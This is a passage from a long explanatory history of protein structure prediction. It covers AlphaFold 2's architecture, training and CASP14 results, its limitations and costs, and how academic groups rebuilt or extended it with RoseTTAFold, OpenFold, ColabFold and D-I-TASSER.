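After the 2018 round, the team decided to spend some time predicting structures without any evolutionary data. In the slides of his Nobel lecture, *Building chemical and biological intuition into protein structure prediction*, Jumper gives the goal as working out how to build physics into a neural network. The restriction also forced the team to throw away its highly tuned systems. A new design seldom beats a tuned one at the first attempt, but AlphaFold 1 depended on co-evolution, so it could not compete with a new design on this task.

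AlphaFold 1 also had a weakness that more tuning could not remove. It predicted all the distances in a protein at once. AlQuraishi points out in his December 2020 blog post *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* that such predictions can contradict one another, in which case no arrangement of points in space satisfies them all. The folding stage had to find a compromise, and the network's training never took the final structure into account.

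In the experiments without evolutionary data, the network alternated between updating a description of the protein and moving the residues in space. Around October 2018, the team fed AlphaFold 1's predicted distances into the new structure-building part. The hybrid scored about 2 GDT points below AlphaFold 1, which was close for a first attempt. Jumper took this as strong evidence that end-to-end training would work, although the academic systems RGN and NEMO had not been competitive.

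The team then redesigned its use of evolutionary data from scratch too. It hid some of the entries in an MSA and trained networks to fill them in. GREMLIN had fitted its couplings in a similar way, but a deep network can learn more complicated patterns than links between pairs of positions. In his slides, Jumper describes the result as "almost immediately better than our earlier work".

Senior led the CASP13 team, and Jumper led its successor. Jumper had turned to machine learning as a doctoral student, after losing access to the specialized computers at D. E. Shaw Research. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), the main account of the new system, has 34 authors, compared with 19 on the AlphaFold 1 paper. Eleven people appear on both lists, including Senior, who is fourth from last on the newer one. A companion paper, *Applying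 and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), lists 19 equal contributors.

In *Nobel Laureate John Jumper*, a talk to start-up founders, Jumper recalls improving the system "1% at a time" through many "midscale ideas". He also says that replacing the older kind of network with a transformer, the design behind modern language models, leaves accuracy about the same. The improvement came from adapting the ideas behind the transformer to proteins.

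### The sequence table and the pair table

AlphaFold 2 first searches sequence databases for relatives of the target protein and searches the PDB for a few structural templates. DeepMind had built one of the sequence databases, BFD, for this purpose. BFD holds 2.2 billion sequences in 66 million families, and several other CASP teams also used it.

The network then works on two tables. One has a row for each sequence in the MSA and a column for each residue. The other has an entry for each pair of residues. Each entry is a list of numbers, and the network learns what they represent during training. A stack of 48 blocks, which DeepMind calls Evoformers, updates both tables repeatedly.

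Within a row of the MSA table, the blocks use attention, a method of collecting information from other positions with a different weight for each. The weight that residue *i* gives to residue *j* is

w<sub>ij</sub> = e<sup>s<sub>ij</sub></sup> / Σ<sub>m</sub> e<sup>s<sub>im</sub></sup>, where s<sub>ij</sub> = q<sub>i</sub> · k<sub>j</sub> / √c + b<sub>ij</sub>

Here q<sub>i</sub> and k<sub>j</sub> are lists of *c* numbers that the network calculates from the two residues. The term b<sub>ij</sub> comes from the pair table. If evidence that two residues are close raises b<sub>ij</sub> by 2, the weight of *j* relative to the other residues grows by a factor of e<sup>2</sup>, or about seven. Attention can connect any two residues in one step, whereas in AlphaFold 1 information had to pass through many layers to cross the map. The blocks also apply attention down each column, comparing the same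 position in different sequences.

Information also flows from the MSA table back to the pair table. For residues *i* and *j*, the block takes each sequence's entries in those two columns, multiplies every number in one entry by every number in the other, and averages the products over all the sequences. If the entries recorded only which amino acid occurs at each position, this average would be f<sub>ij</sub>(a,b), the pair frequency from which direct coupling analysis starts. AlphaFold 2 therefore calculates something like a co-evolution statistic in every block, from entries it has already refined, whereas rawMSA, an earlier academic network, did this only once.

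### Triangles of residues

The pair table has to describe a shape that can exist in three dimensions. The distances among any three residues limit one another, a rule known as the triangle inequality, so the entry for two residues has to agree with the entries that link them to a third. In simplified form, one of the updates is

z<sub>ij</sub> ← z<sub>ij</sub> + Σ<sub>k</sub> a<sub>ik</sub> b<sub>jk</sub>

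where z<sub>ij</sub> is the entry for residues *i* and *j*, and the network calculates a<sub>ik</sub> and b<sub>jk</sub> from the entries that link each of them to a third residue *k*. For a protein of 384 residues, this means about 57 million combinations in each update. A second kind of update applies attention to the same triangles. Jumper and colleagues developed the multiplication as a cheaper replacement for triangle attention. They found that either gives accurate structures alone, but that the two together do better.

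Neither update enforces the triangle inequality. Both make it easy for the network to combine the relevant entries, and training determines how it does so. Many researchers, including AlQuraishi's group, had tried to impose such constraints mathematically. AlQuraishi, who reviewed the paper, thinks it is better as a general approach to build knowledge of the problem into how information travels through the network, as he wrote in *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper*, a July 2021 blog post.

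### From the tables to atom positions

The next part, the structure module, treats each residue as a rigid triangle of three backbone atoms. All the triangles start with the same position and orientation, and eight rounds of updates move them into place. They do not have to stay connected, so the network can correct every part of the protein at once without each change disturbing the rest of the chain. A penalty late in training encourages proper links between neighbouring residues, and a short energy minimisation after the prediction repairs any remaining faults.

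The module uses a geometric form of attention called invariant point attention. For each residue, it places several points relative to that residue's triangle, and it gives more weight to pairs of residues whose points lie close together. Rotating the whole protein doesn't change these distances or the weights based on them, so the predicted movements rotate with the protein, a property called equivariance. Without it, a network has to learn from examples that rotating a protein does not change its shape.

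The main training score, frame-aligned point error (FAPE), compares the predicted and true structures from the position of every residue in turn:

FAPE = average over *k* and *i* of min(c, |x<sub>i</sub><sup>(k)</sup> − y<sub>i</sub><sup>(k)</sup>|)

For each residue *k*, the calculation lays the predicted triangle exactly over the true one. It then measures the distance from each predicted atom, x<sub>i</sub><sup>(k)</sup>, to its true position, y<sub>i</sub><sup>(k)</sup>. Any distance greater than the cap *c* counts as *c*.

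A model might predict each of a protein's two equally large domains perfectly but place one 30 Å out of position relative to the other. Half of the comparisons are within a domain and give no error. The other half are between domains, and a 10 Å cap counts them as 10 Å instead of about 30 Å. The score is then 5 Å instead of about 15 Å, so a misplaced domain does not dominate the training signal.

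FAPE also distinguishes a protein from its mirror image, which a table of distances cannot do. The distances between atoms are all the same in the mirror image, but many atoms are on the wrong side when viewed from any one residue.

The program feeds its results back into the network and reruns it three times, which DeepMind calls recycling. To see how a structure developed, the team trained a separate structure module for each of the network's 48 blocks, which gave 192 intermediate structures per protein over the four passes. For LmrP, a bacterial transporter, the network found the structure of each domain within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a coronavirus protein with few known relatives, it kept rearranging the helices and strands through almost the entire depth of the network.

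### Training on predicted structures

The PDB is small compared with the data sets used in most deep learning, so the team added the network's own predictions to the training data, a procedure called self-distillation. It first trained a network on the PDB and used it to predict structures for 355,993 sequences. It then kept the most confident predictions and trained a new network from scratch, taking 75% of the examples from the predictions and 25% from the PDB.

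A network could learn from the predictions of an identical network because it had to reach the same answer from less information. The first network had the full MSA for each protein, while the second received a reduced MSA and only part of the chain. Throughout training, the network also had to fill in hidden entries in the MSA, as in the team's earlier experiments.

AlphaFold 2 also estimates its accuracy for each residue. On 10,795 protein chains published after its training data cut-off, the average estimate for a chain had a correlation of 0.76 with the true accuracy. At CASP14, the team ran five trained models on each target and ranked the results by this estimate.

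### Running the system during the round

DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in the category that allows human intervention. Researchers took weekly turns running it and checked every prediction using a standard set of plots. The team tested the whole system daily for any loss of accuracy caused by code changes. Predictions took less than a day, which left time to investigate doubtful ones before CASP's deadline.

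The team made significant changes by hand for three targets.

- **T1044**, an RNA polymerase from a virus that infects bacteria, has 2,180 residues. The network had trained on pieces of up to 256 residues, and parts of its full-length model came out unfolded. The team predicted some domains separately and used them as artificial templates for the whole chain.
- **T1024** is the transporter LmrP, which can open towards either side of the cell membrane. All five of the original models showed almost the same shape. The researchers cut the MSA from 5,702 sequences to 30 so that templates would have more influence, and obtained the other shape. One of these models, submitted third, was the best match to the measured structure from any group.
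- **T1064** is ORF8, for which the first search found only 19 sequences. The team added five more and trained an experimental version of the network to produce several different answers.

These changes raised the average GDT_TS over all domains by 1.14 points. The team also looked for ways to avoid such work. Further training on 384-residue pieces solved most of the problem with long chains, and the automatic system at the end of the round did almost exactly as well as the submitted models.

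### The results

Ninety-seven research groups took part in CASP14, and the conference took place online because of the pandemic. AlphaFold 2's median GDT_TS was 92.4. For 87 of its 92 domains, the best of its five models scored above 70, and for 58 it scored above 90.

| Measure | AlphaFold 2 | Next best |
|---|---|---|
| Summed score in the assessors' ranking | 244.0 | 90.8 |
| Median backbone error | 0.96 Å | 2.8 Å |
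| Median error over all atoms | 1.5 Å | 3.5 Å |

Both error measures leave out the worst 5% of residues in each model, which are often loose ends of the protein chain or faults in the experimental structure. With all residues included, AlQuraishi gives a median backbone error of 1.6 Å. A carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide, so the typical error was about the size of an atom with or without those residues.

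By AlQuraishi's count, AlphaFold 2 made the best prediction for 88 of 97 targets, whereas the first AlphaFold had done so for about a third of its targets. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found only four targets on which another group had a higher GDT_TS. The figures are probably compatible, since 88 and four add up to the 92 domains in DeepMind's count.

AlphaFold 2's lead was largest on hard targets. On some, it scored almost 90, while the next best method scored about 20, which is no better than chance. Oxford Protein Informatics Group's *CASP14*, a blog post by a doctoral student who attended, compares models of ORF8. AlphaFold 2 arranged the strands in the protein's core correctly, but Baker's and Zhang's groups did not. All three groups found the fold of T1046s1, an easier target made of helices, but only AlphaFold 2 accurately reproduced a bend in the first helix, with an error of 0.48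 Å.

Known structures gave less help with the CASP14 targets than with those of recent rounds, so an unusually easy round cannot explain these scores. AlphaFold 2 was also accurate beyond the targets CASP selected, with a median backbone error of 1.46 Å on 3,144 newly published protein chains without a close template.

After CASP13, AlQuraishi expected the field to need until the late 2020s to get the details right for most targets. By CASP14, other groups had made the kind of progress he expected. Their best methods beat AlphaFold 1's 2018 results, and automatic servers roughly matched those results.

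Experimenters could use some of the models immediately. Henning Tidow's group had worked for about two years on the structure of FoxB, a bacterial membrane protein. The group used DeepMind's model to make a first estimate of the wave alignment missing from its X-ray data, and solved the structure within hours. Osnat Herzberg's group found a mistake in its structure of a viral protein after comparing it with DeepMind's prediction.

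### The five weakest targets

AlphaFold 2 scored below 70 on five domains. Experimenters had determined the structures of two of them by NMR, and the other three belong to complexes of several chains.

For T1029, one of the two NMR targets, AlphaFold 2's model fitted the NMR data better than the experimenters' structure did. When researchers reanalysed the data with the help of the model, the revised structure agreed with the prediction at a GDT_TS of 89, so most of the apparent error had been in the measurement. For the other target, T1027, *AlphaFold Models of Small Proteins Rival the Accuracy of Solution NMR Structures* reports that the model fitted the data less well than the experimental structure. T1027 is a flexible protein that moves between shapes, and Jumper and colleagues suggest that their model may show one of the less common ones.

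The weakest of the three from complexes was T1047s1, with a best score of about 50. Many copies of this protein join to form part of the bacterial flagellum, the tail that propels the cell, and part of each copy fits into its neighbour. AlphaFold 2 predicted the protein's long sheet but gave it the wrong curl and angle. Kryshtafovych and colleagues hesitate to call this a failure of computation, because CASP had not told the predictors how the copies fit together.

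The assessor Daniel Rigden examined 105 residues in seven targets where even the best models differed from the crystal structure. Of these, 64 lay close to a neighbouring molecule in the crystal, which had probably pushed them into a different position. For those 64 residues, the models may be closer than the crystal structure to the protein's shape in a cell.

### What "solved" covered

Kryshtafovych and colleagues declared the problem solved "at least for single, ordered, proteins". AlQuraishi agreed, and defined the achievement as predicting a single chain to within 3 or 4 Å more than 90% of the time, given a list of related sequences. His definition excludes proteins that need a metal or other helper molecule to fold, and those stable only as part of a complex. AlphaFold 2 still predicted some of these proteins correctly. In one target, it placed the residues around a zinc atom correctly,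 although its input did not include the zinc.

AlphaFold 2's need for related sequences limited its accuracy, but the evidence on how much is mixed. On CASP14's hardest targets, accuracy did not fall as the number of related sequences decreased. In DeepMind's much larger test, accuracy fell substantially when a protein had fewer than about 30 of them. The larger test is the better guide for the average protein because the CASP sample was small, although some proteins with no known relatives still had accurate models.

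Protein complexes remained largely unsolved. In *Target highlights in CASP14*, experimenters who had supplied targets describe cases in which predictors modelled each chain accurately but assembled the chains incorrectly. They also thought the modelling of loops could be improved. Even for a single chain, AlphaFold 2 could not predict which of several shapes an experiment would capture. In the measured LmrP structure, for example, a large molecule in the central channel held the protein open to the outside, and nothing in the sequence indicated this.

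AlQuraishi expected most of these gaps to become engineering problems, because researchers now knew that a solution was possible and roughly what it would take. He excluded the process of folding, about which AlphaFold 2 revealed little. His forecast has proved only partly right. Predictions of complexes improved greatly at the next CASP, but by 2024 the organisers saw progress levelling off in some key areas.

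### What each part contributed

DeepMind measured the contribution of individual parts of AlphaFold 2 by removing them, a procedure called ablation. It also tested several choices in how it ran the system. The table shows the effects on accuracy at CASP14.

| Change | Effect on average GDT_TS |
|---|---|
| Remove invariant point attention | Down 2 or 3 |
| Remove BFD | Down 0.4 |
| Remove MGnify, another large sequence database | Down 0.7 |
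| Remove both databases | Down 6.1 |
| Skip the final energy minimisation | No loss |
| Rank the five models by confidence, compared with their average | Up 0.69 |
| Intervene by hand, compared with the system at the time | Up 1.14 |

Many researchers were surprised by how little AlphaFold 2 depended on invariant point attention. Equivariance was a popular topic in machine learning, and some took AlphaFold 2 as proof of its importance. Jumper says that removing invariant point attention lowered accuracy by two or three GDT points, out of the roughly 30 by which AlphaFold 2 improved on AlphaFold 1. AlQuraishi adds that accuracy hardly changed as long as recycling stayed on. The network could evidently determine most of the structure before any explicit 3D reasoning.

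But removing one part at a time can understate its importance when another part can compensate for it. Removing each of the two databases separately lowered the score by a total of 1.1 points, while removing both lowered it by 6.1. Most targets hardly changed, but a few lost more than 20 points because their relatives appear mainly in those databases. Recycling may similarly make up for missing geometric attention, and each triangle update can partly replace the other. The ablations therefore show that equivariance alone does not explain the 30 points, but they do not show how much each component contributed.

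Jumper says that "all of it" mattered in AlphaFold 2's design, including minor features such as the starting values of the network's weights. He also cites a later academic experiment as evidence that design was important, in which a version of AlphaFold 2 trained on 1% of the data performed at least as well as AlphaFold 1.

### The cost of training

DeepMind trained the network on 128 cores of its parent company's TPU v3 chips, which are specialised for machine learning. The first stage took about seven days and the final stage about four:

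128 cores × 11 days × 24 hours = 33,792 core-hours

Jumper estimated that one core is roughly equivalent to one graphics card. By that estimate, a single run used about 1,400 card-days, or nine times the computation used in the final training of all four AlphaFold 1 networks.

To produce the CASP14 system, the team had to train an earlier model to make the predictions for self-distillation, and then five final models. Six complete runs would take about 203,000 core-hours. The total would be about 117,000 if the five final models shared the first week of training and differed only in the last four days. Predicting the 355,993 structures would add about 6,000 hours on a graphics card, assuming each took one minute, the later program's speed for a medium-sized protein.

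The Oxford post estimated that renting the hardware for one training run would cost between $25,000 and $200,000. It put the cost of computing for the whole project at several million dollars, but this was a guess made before DeepMind published its method.

Running the trained system also took a lot of computing power at first. Hassabis said each prediction took five to 40 graphics cards and a few hours to a few days. AlQuraishi could not see why it needed so much. One reason was that the CASP14 version ran the main network repeatedly on different samples of the MSA and combined the results. DeepMind later found that this hardly improved accuracy, and dropping it made the network eight times faster. One model of a 384-residue protein then took about a minute on a single card, not counting the database search.

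The *Nature* paper reports the computing used for the successful training runs but not for the earlier experiments. These included the work without evolutionary data, the October 2018 hybrid and every idea the team tested and dropped. Jumper told the start-up founders that most of the computing in such a project goes into ideas that fail.

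## How academic groups rebuilt AlphaFold 2

After CASP14, academic groups knew that a neural network could accurately predict the structures of most single proteins, and they knew roughly how DeepMind had done it. Baker's laboratory worked from a conference talk and had its own system within months. AlQuraishi's group later used DeepMind's paper and code to train a near-exact copy of AlphaFold 2. Zhang's group built AlphaFold 2 itself into a larger program.

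### From a conference talk to RoseTTAFold

DeepMind disclosed much less at CASP14 than it had two years earlier. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, AlQuraishi complains that its presentation "barely resembled a methods talk", whereas the 2018 talks had given many groups enough detail to reproduce the results immediately. *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* (Baek, DiMaio and colleagues, 2021) lists the five ideas the team took from the CASP14 presentation: starting from the multiple sequence alignment itself, using attention, passing information between a sequence track and a pair track, refining the atom positions with an equivariant network, and training end to end.

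The list does not include the triangle updates, recycling or training on predicted structures, which DeepMind described in its paper in July 2021. Without a published method, the group tried many ways of connecting the parts of a network. It first built a two-track network that did considerably better than trRosetta, the program the group had used for its CASP14 entries.

Minkyung Baek, the postdoc who led the work, and her colleagues then added a third track for the backbone coordinates. RoseTTAFold's three tracks exchange information throughout, whereas AlphaFold 2's structure module starts only after the network has finished with the sequences and pairs. If the emerging structure brings two residues together, for example, RoseTTAFold can use this when it next compares their columns in the MSA. The three-track network beat the two-track one, which had a similar design and was trained on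 the same data, so the third track probably helped. AlphaFold 2 gets a similar benefit from recycling, which feeds a finished structure back to the start of the network.

The group's graphics cards had too little memory to train on large proteins, so it trained RoseTTAFold on pairs of separate stretches from the same chain, each pair totalling 260 residues. To predict a whole protein, RoseTTAFold averages its results over many such pairs. One version produces the backbone directly. The other passes predicted distances and orientations to Rosetta, which builds the full model, including side chains. The Rosetta version was more accurate and, for proteins of over 400 residues, needed a card with only 8 gigabytes of memory, compared with 24 for the direct version.

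*RoseTTAFold* (2021), the announcement from Baker's Institute for Protein Design, advertised a structure in "as little as ten minutes on a single gaming computer". That is the network's running time for a protein of under 400 residues. Searching for related sequences and templates takes about another hour and a half.

On the CASP14 targets, RoseTTAFold was less accurate than AlphaFold 2 but beat the two best automatic servers, Zhang's and Baker's, as well as the entry from Baker's group that had come second overall. The structures of those targets were already public, but RoseTTAFold also did well in CAMEO, the weekly blind test. It outperformed every other server there on 69 medium and hard targets from mid-May to mid-June 2021, though DeepMind had no server in the test.

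Baek and colleagues suggest that a gap remained because their hardware limited the size of the network, their design or training score may have been worse, and DeepMind had used several graphics cards for days on a single prediction. The last reason now looks weak because DeepMind later found that most of this extra computing hardly improved accuracy. The remaining explanations are the network's size and design, including anything DeepMind had not mentioned in the talk.

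RoseTTAFold was already accurate enough to be useful. The group took four sets of X-ray data that nobody had been able to solve by starting from known structures. RoseTTAFold's models led to solutions for all four, and trRosetta's for none. The network could also predict complexes, although it had been trained only on single proteins. In training it had been given two stretches of a protein with a gap between them, so the group could give it two different proteins instead. Many of the resulting models were very close to the measured complexes.

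Users soon found that AlphaFold 2 could also predict protein interactions. Jumper recalls that two days after DeepMind released the code, a researcher joined two proteins with a linker and obtained the best predictions of protein interactions then available. Baek found that a large gap in the residue numbering worked in place of a linker. DeepMind then retrained AlphaFold 2 on protein complexes to produce AlphaFold-Multimer, which performed better still. At the time, only DeepMind could retrain the system, as *OpenFold* (Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues, 2024) explains.

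### A copy that others could train

DeepMind had released AlphaFold 2's trained weights and the code for running it, but not the training code or the MSAs used in training. Researchers could make predictions and adjust how the program ran, but they could not easily train it for a new task or test how it learned. In 2021 AlQuraishi, by then a professor at Columbia University, founded OpenFold with Nazim Bouatta and Gustaf Ahdritz to supply the missing parts.

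Producing the MSAs took four million hours of donated computing, according to Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*. Training took about 50,000 hours on Nvidia A100 graphics cards. The group had 44 of them, so this was equivalent to about 47 days of continuous use:

50,000 hours / (44 cards × 24 hours) ≈ 47 days

DeepMind used 128 processor cores and updated the network after every 128 proteins. OpenFold approximated this by processing three rounds of 44 proteins, or 132 in all, before each update. A smaller cluster can therefore follow nearly the same procedure, but more slowly.

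OpenFold's computing came from the Flatiron Institute (a private research institute in New York), the Texas Advanced Computing Center, the volunteer research group OpenBioML, and the companies Stability AI and Nvidia. The OpenFold paper has 34 authors, as many as DeepMind's, and one of them is Emad Mostaque, who founded Stability AI. The project was academic in its leadership and openness, but it relied on computing that a university laboratory does not normally have. In June 2022, OpenFold announced that drug companies would help fund its further research in return for a say in its direction.

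Ahdritz and colleagues measured accuracy mainly with lDDT, a score that compares distances within the model to the same distances in the measured structure:

lDDT = (F<sub>0.5</sub> + F<sub>1</sub> + F<sub>2</sub> + F<sub>4</sub>) / 4

F<sub>0.5</sub> is the fraction of distances that are right to within 0.5 Å, F<sub>1</sub> the fraction right to within 1 Å, and so on. The score counts only pairs of atoms that are near each other in the measured structure, so a well-predicted domain in the wrong place lowers the score only slightly.

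| Test | OpenFold | AlphaFold 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average lDDT, nearly 200 CAMEO proteins | 0.911 | 0.913 |
| Average GDT_TS, 90 domains from CASP15 | 73.8 | 74.6 |

OpenFold did at least as well as AlphaFold 2 on exactly half of the CASP15 domains. The two systems are equivalent for most purposes, but OpenFold's training depended on AlphaFold 2. AlphaFold 2 was trained partly on structures predicted by an earlier version of itself. *OpenProteinSet* explains that training such a version was too expensive for the OpenFold group, so the group used DeepMind's weights to predict about 270,000 structures. These supplied roughly three quarters of OpenFold's training examples.

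AlQuraishi told Understanding AI that AlphaFold 2 was such a "marvel of engineering" that OpenFold's first training run largely reproduced it. But a bug made the program discard the templates for all the predicted structures during the first and longest phase of that run. The group fixed the bug for the later phases but could not afford to start again. OpenFold remained worse than AlphaFold 2 at some tasks that depend on templates.

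The group also improved on DeepMind's training procedure, under which some runs stalled at an lDDT of about 0.3 for thousands of steps. DeepMind had capped large errors for every protein in about 90% of the batches, which left the network little to learn from in those batches early in training. When OpenFold instead capped them for about 90% of the proteins in each batch, all 15 test runs learned quickly, compared with two of five under the old method. Prediction also became three to four times faster, and one GPU could handle chains of more than 4,000 residues.

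Other researchers have used OpenFold, a copy of AlphaFold 2, or retrained AlphaFold 2 themselves to study questions that DeepMind's release left open. *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* uses OpenFold's public list of training structures to check whether AlphaFold 2 had probably seen both folds of proteins that switch between two. Every structure in the paper's data set was on the list. Patrick Bryant and Frank Noé retrained AlphaFold 2 on data from which they had removed the alternative shapes of proteins. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* reports that the retrained network found 57% of the missing shapes but consistently failed on large changes of fold.

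### Training on less than 1% of the structures

OpenFold reached about 90% of its final accuracy after 1,500 GPU hours, or 3% of the total training time. The group could therefore train it many times on smaller datasets.

In the first experiment, Ahdritz and colleagues drew random subsets of 17,000, 10,000, 5,000, 2,500, 2,000 and 1,000 chains from the roughly 132,000 in the full set. They trained a network on each subset for at least 7,000 steps, with and without templates, and tested the networks on the CAMEO proteins. They left out AlphaFold 2's predicted structures because these would have brought in information from the full set.

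Trained on all the data, the network peaked at an lDDT of 0.83 after 20,000 steps. Trained on 10,000 chains, or 7.6% of the data, it passed 0.81 after 7,000 steps. Accuracy declined gradually as the subsets shrank. With 1,000 chains, or 0.76% of the data, the lDDT was 0.64, slightly above the median of 0.62 that AlphaFold 1 achieved at CASP13. Templates made little difference on average.

Even small random subsets contain varied structures, so in a second experiment the group removed whole types of structure, using CATH, a standard classification of protein domains. An "architecture" in CATH is a general arrangement of helices and strands, and a "topology" also specifies how the chain connects them. The group set aside some topologies or architectures for testing, then trained on smaller and smaller shares of the rest. The table gives the scores on the usual CAMEO proteins.

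| Available for training | Average lDDT |
|---|---|
| All remaining topologies | 0.806 |
| Half of them | 0.786 |
| 10% | 0.678 |
| 5% | 0.567 |
| All remaining architectures | 0.795 |
| Half of them | 0.763 |
| 10% | 0.627 |
| 5% | 0.586 |
| Mostly helical proteins only | 0.689 |
| Mostly sheet proteins only | 0.713 |

The variety of the training chains mattered more than their number. The 6,400 chains from 10% of topologies produced a worse network than 5,000 chains chosen at random. But even networks trained on almost no sheets, or almost no helices, scored above 0.7 on domains containing both. The group concludes that the network learns mostly from local patterns and does not need training examples of a protein's overall fold.

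### Were the ideas worth a hundredfold increase in data?

Jumper treats the 1,000-chain result as a measure of what DeepMind's research contributed, and argues that the new ideas helped as much as a hundredfold increase in data would have. Ahdritz and colleagues similarly call the new design 100 times more data-efficient.

The figure of 100 compares OpenFold's small training set with its full set of 132,000 chains, not with AlphaFold 1's training set. The OpenFold paper puts AlphaFold 1's training set at over 100,000, but Senior and colleagues, who built AlphaFold 1, used 29,427 domains. *A Review of Deep Learning Methods for Antibodies* gives the same number and adds that DeepMind kept only one representative from each group of similar sequences. By that count, OpenFold matched AlphaFold 1 with about a 29th of the data.

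The two scores also come from different proteins. AlphaFold 1 scored 0.62 on CASP13 targets, which are harder to predict than the average newly measured structure, while OpenFold scored 0.64 on CAMEO proteins from 2021 and 2022. OpenFold also had newer sequence databases, but its small networks had a short training run and no predicted structures to learn from, which probably lowered their scores.

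A more basic problem is that nobody retrained AlphaFold 1 on less data. If it would have scored 0.61 with only 3,000 domains, then most of its training set added almost nothing, and matching it with 1,000 chains is much less impressive than a factor of 29 suggests. OpenFold's own score rose by only about 0.02 when its training set grew 13-fold, from 10,000 chains to 132,000. When more data helps this little, a small improvement in design can raise the score as much as a many-fold increase in data.

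Besides their 1,000 training structures, the small networks had an MSA for every test protein, and direct coupling analysis had shown that an MSA can reveal contacts without any training on structures. Ahdritz and colleagues point this out and warn that the design may not work as well on problems without co-evolution. They add that the briefly trained networks had not learned the rarer local structures. lDDT probably makes the networks with less varied training data look better than they are, because the loss of variety hurt the overall arrangement of the chain more than its local details.

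The experiment therefore supports Jumper's general point but not his number. AlphaFold 2's design needed far fewer structures than DeepMind had, so the size of the PDB cannot explain most of AlphaFold 2's improvement over AlphaFold 1. It also cannot explain DeepMind's lead over the universities, which had access to the same archive.

### ColabFold

ColabFold, by Milot Mirdita and colleagues, made AlphaFold 2 quicker and easier to run while keeping DeepMind's trained network. Its main change was a much faster search for related sequences, the step that took most of the time in both AlphaFold 2 and RoseTTAFold. *Deep learning for protein structure prediction and design* describes the loss of accuracy as minimal. Biologists can run ColabFold in a web browser on sequences of up to about 1,000 residues. It runs on Google's computers through a service called Google Colaboratory, so they need no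 hardware of their own.

### D-I-TASSER and the return of simulation

Zhang's group kept the folding simulation that AlphaFold 2 had seemed to make unnecessary. Zhang says in NUS Computing's *Blending AI and physics to see proteins in 3D* that "proteins are physical systems" and that the forces between their atoms "still matter" for getting a physically sound structure.

Zheng, Wuyun and colleagues (2025) describe the new program in *Deep-learning-based single-domain and multidomain protein structure prediction with D-I-TASSER*. The program searches several large sequence databases, builds a number of candidate MSAs, and uses a neural network to choose the best. Two of the group's own networks and AlphaFold 2 then predict distances and other restraints from this MSA. Finally, the program cuts up templates and reassembles the pieces by replica exchange, as I-TASSER always had, with the new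 restraints added to the energy function. The group could keep all of I-TASSER's older energy terms because replica exchange, unlike AlphaFold 1's gradient descent, does not need a differentiable energy function.

For long proteins, D-I-TASSER also divides the chain into domains and prepares MSAs, templates and restraints for each. It then folds the whole chain using restraints within and between domains.

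The group tested the program on 500 single domains with no good template, after excluding any known structure that shared more than 30% of the target's sequence. It repeated the comparison on the 176 domains whose structures were released after May 2022, which none of the AlphaFold versions could have trained on.

| Program | Average TM-score, 500 domains | Average TM-score, 176 newer domains |
|---|---|---|
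| D-I-TASSER | 0.870 | 0.810 |
| AlphaFold 3 | 0.849 | 0.766 |
| AlphaFold 2.3 | 0.829 | 0.739 |

I-TASSER without deep learning scored 0.419 on the 500 domains. Most of D-I-TASSER's lead over AlphaFold 2 came from 148 difficult domains, where D-I-TASSER averaged 0.707 and AlphaFold 2 averaged 0.598. On the other 352, where both programs scored above 0.8, the averages were 0.938 and 0.925.

The group's ablations suggest that the simulation was not the main reason for the lead. Without the new MSA method, D-I-TASSER scored 0.836, hardly more than AlphaFold 2. Without AlphaFold 2's restraints, it scored 0.749, well below AlphaFold 2. When all its distances came from AlphaFold 2, it scored 0.857. D-I-TASSER is therefore good evidence that an academic group could improve on DeepMind's system by building around it, but it does little to show that the group could have replaced it.

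The program also came first in modelling how domains fit together at CASP15, a blind test held in 2022 that DeepMind did not enter. Its summed score was 35.5, compared with 25.0 for the runner-up, according to *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction*. But in *Beyond structure prediction*, Mo, Jia and Zhang (2026) still list domain orientation among the field's unsolved problems, along with proteins that have no detectable relatives.

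### Copying a known solution

All these groups had the advantage of knowing that a solution existed, because DeepMind had already found one. Before CASP14, the evidence on end-to-end training was discouraging because RGN and NEMO had not been competitive. A group that tried it and got poor results could reasonably have given up then, but after CASP14 it would have had good reason to look for a mistake in its own work.

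Academic groups already had some of the ideas behind AlphaFold 2. AlQuraishi writes in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* that his group had spent two years refining structures with equivariant networks, and that the networks' heavy computing needs had slowed the group down. Such groups learned from DeepMind's talk which ideas had worked together, so they could ignore many alternatives.

The resources needed to rebuild AlphaFold 2 are also a poor guide to those needed to develop it. Jumper considers the computing for its final training run to be within academic reach, and OpenFold supports this, at least for a group with generous donors. But OpenFold's 50,000 hours went into training a design DeepMind had already chosen. AlQuraishi expected outsiders to hear only about the finished system, not the many approaches DeepMind may have tried first. By copying the finished design, academic groups could avoid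 the failed approaches without knowing what they were.

RoseTTAFold is the best evidence of what a university laboratory could do because its developers had the least information about AlphaFold 2 to work from. They added a third track of their own to the network design and overtook every other academic method within months, but they did not match AlphaFold 2 before DeepMind published the details of its method.

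## Company protein research after 2020

Tencent and Baidu, two of China's largest internet companies, entered CASP14 alongside DeepMind, but neither came close to AlphaFold 2. Meta, ByteDance and several start-ups later built their own structure predictors. DeepMind shared its next system much less freely than AlphaFold 2, and in 2026 it dissolved the team.

### Tencent and Baidu at CASP14

Tencent's AI Lab submitted several versions of a program called tFold, and Baidu entered as BaiduUSA. The table compares them with some academic groups on CASP's summed score. The full ranking has 146 entries because many laboratories entered more than once.

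| Entry | Team | Summed score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold2 | DeepMind | 244.0 | 1 |
| BAKER | Baker's laboratory | 90.8 | 2 |
| Zhang | Zhang's laboratory | 67.9 | 5 |
| tFold_human | Tencent | 61.3 | 7 |
| RaptorX | Xu's group | 38.0 | 39 |
| BaiduUSA | Baidu | −41.1 | 77 |

Baidu's total score makes its models look worse than they were. About half of the deficit comes from a two-point penalty for each of the ten domains it did not predict. On the other 82, its models averaged a quarter of a standard deviation below the field.

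Tencent did better, and one of its tFold entries came first in CASP's ranking of contact predictions for free-modelling domains. Two years earlier, having the best contacts would have been a great advantage in predicting structures, but DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 no longer needed a separate contact stage.

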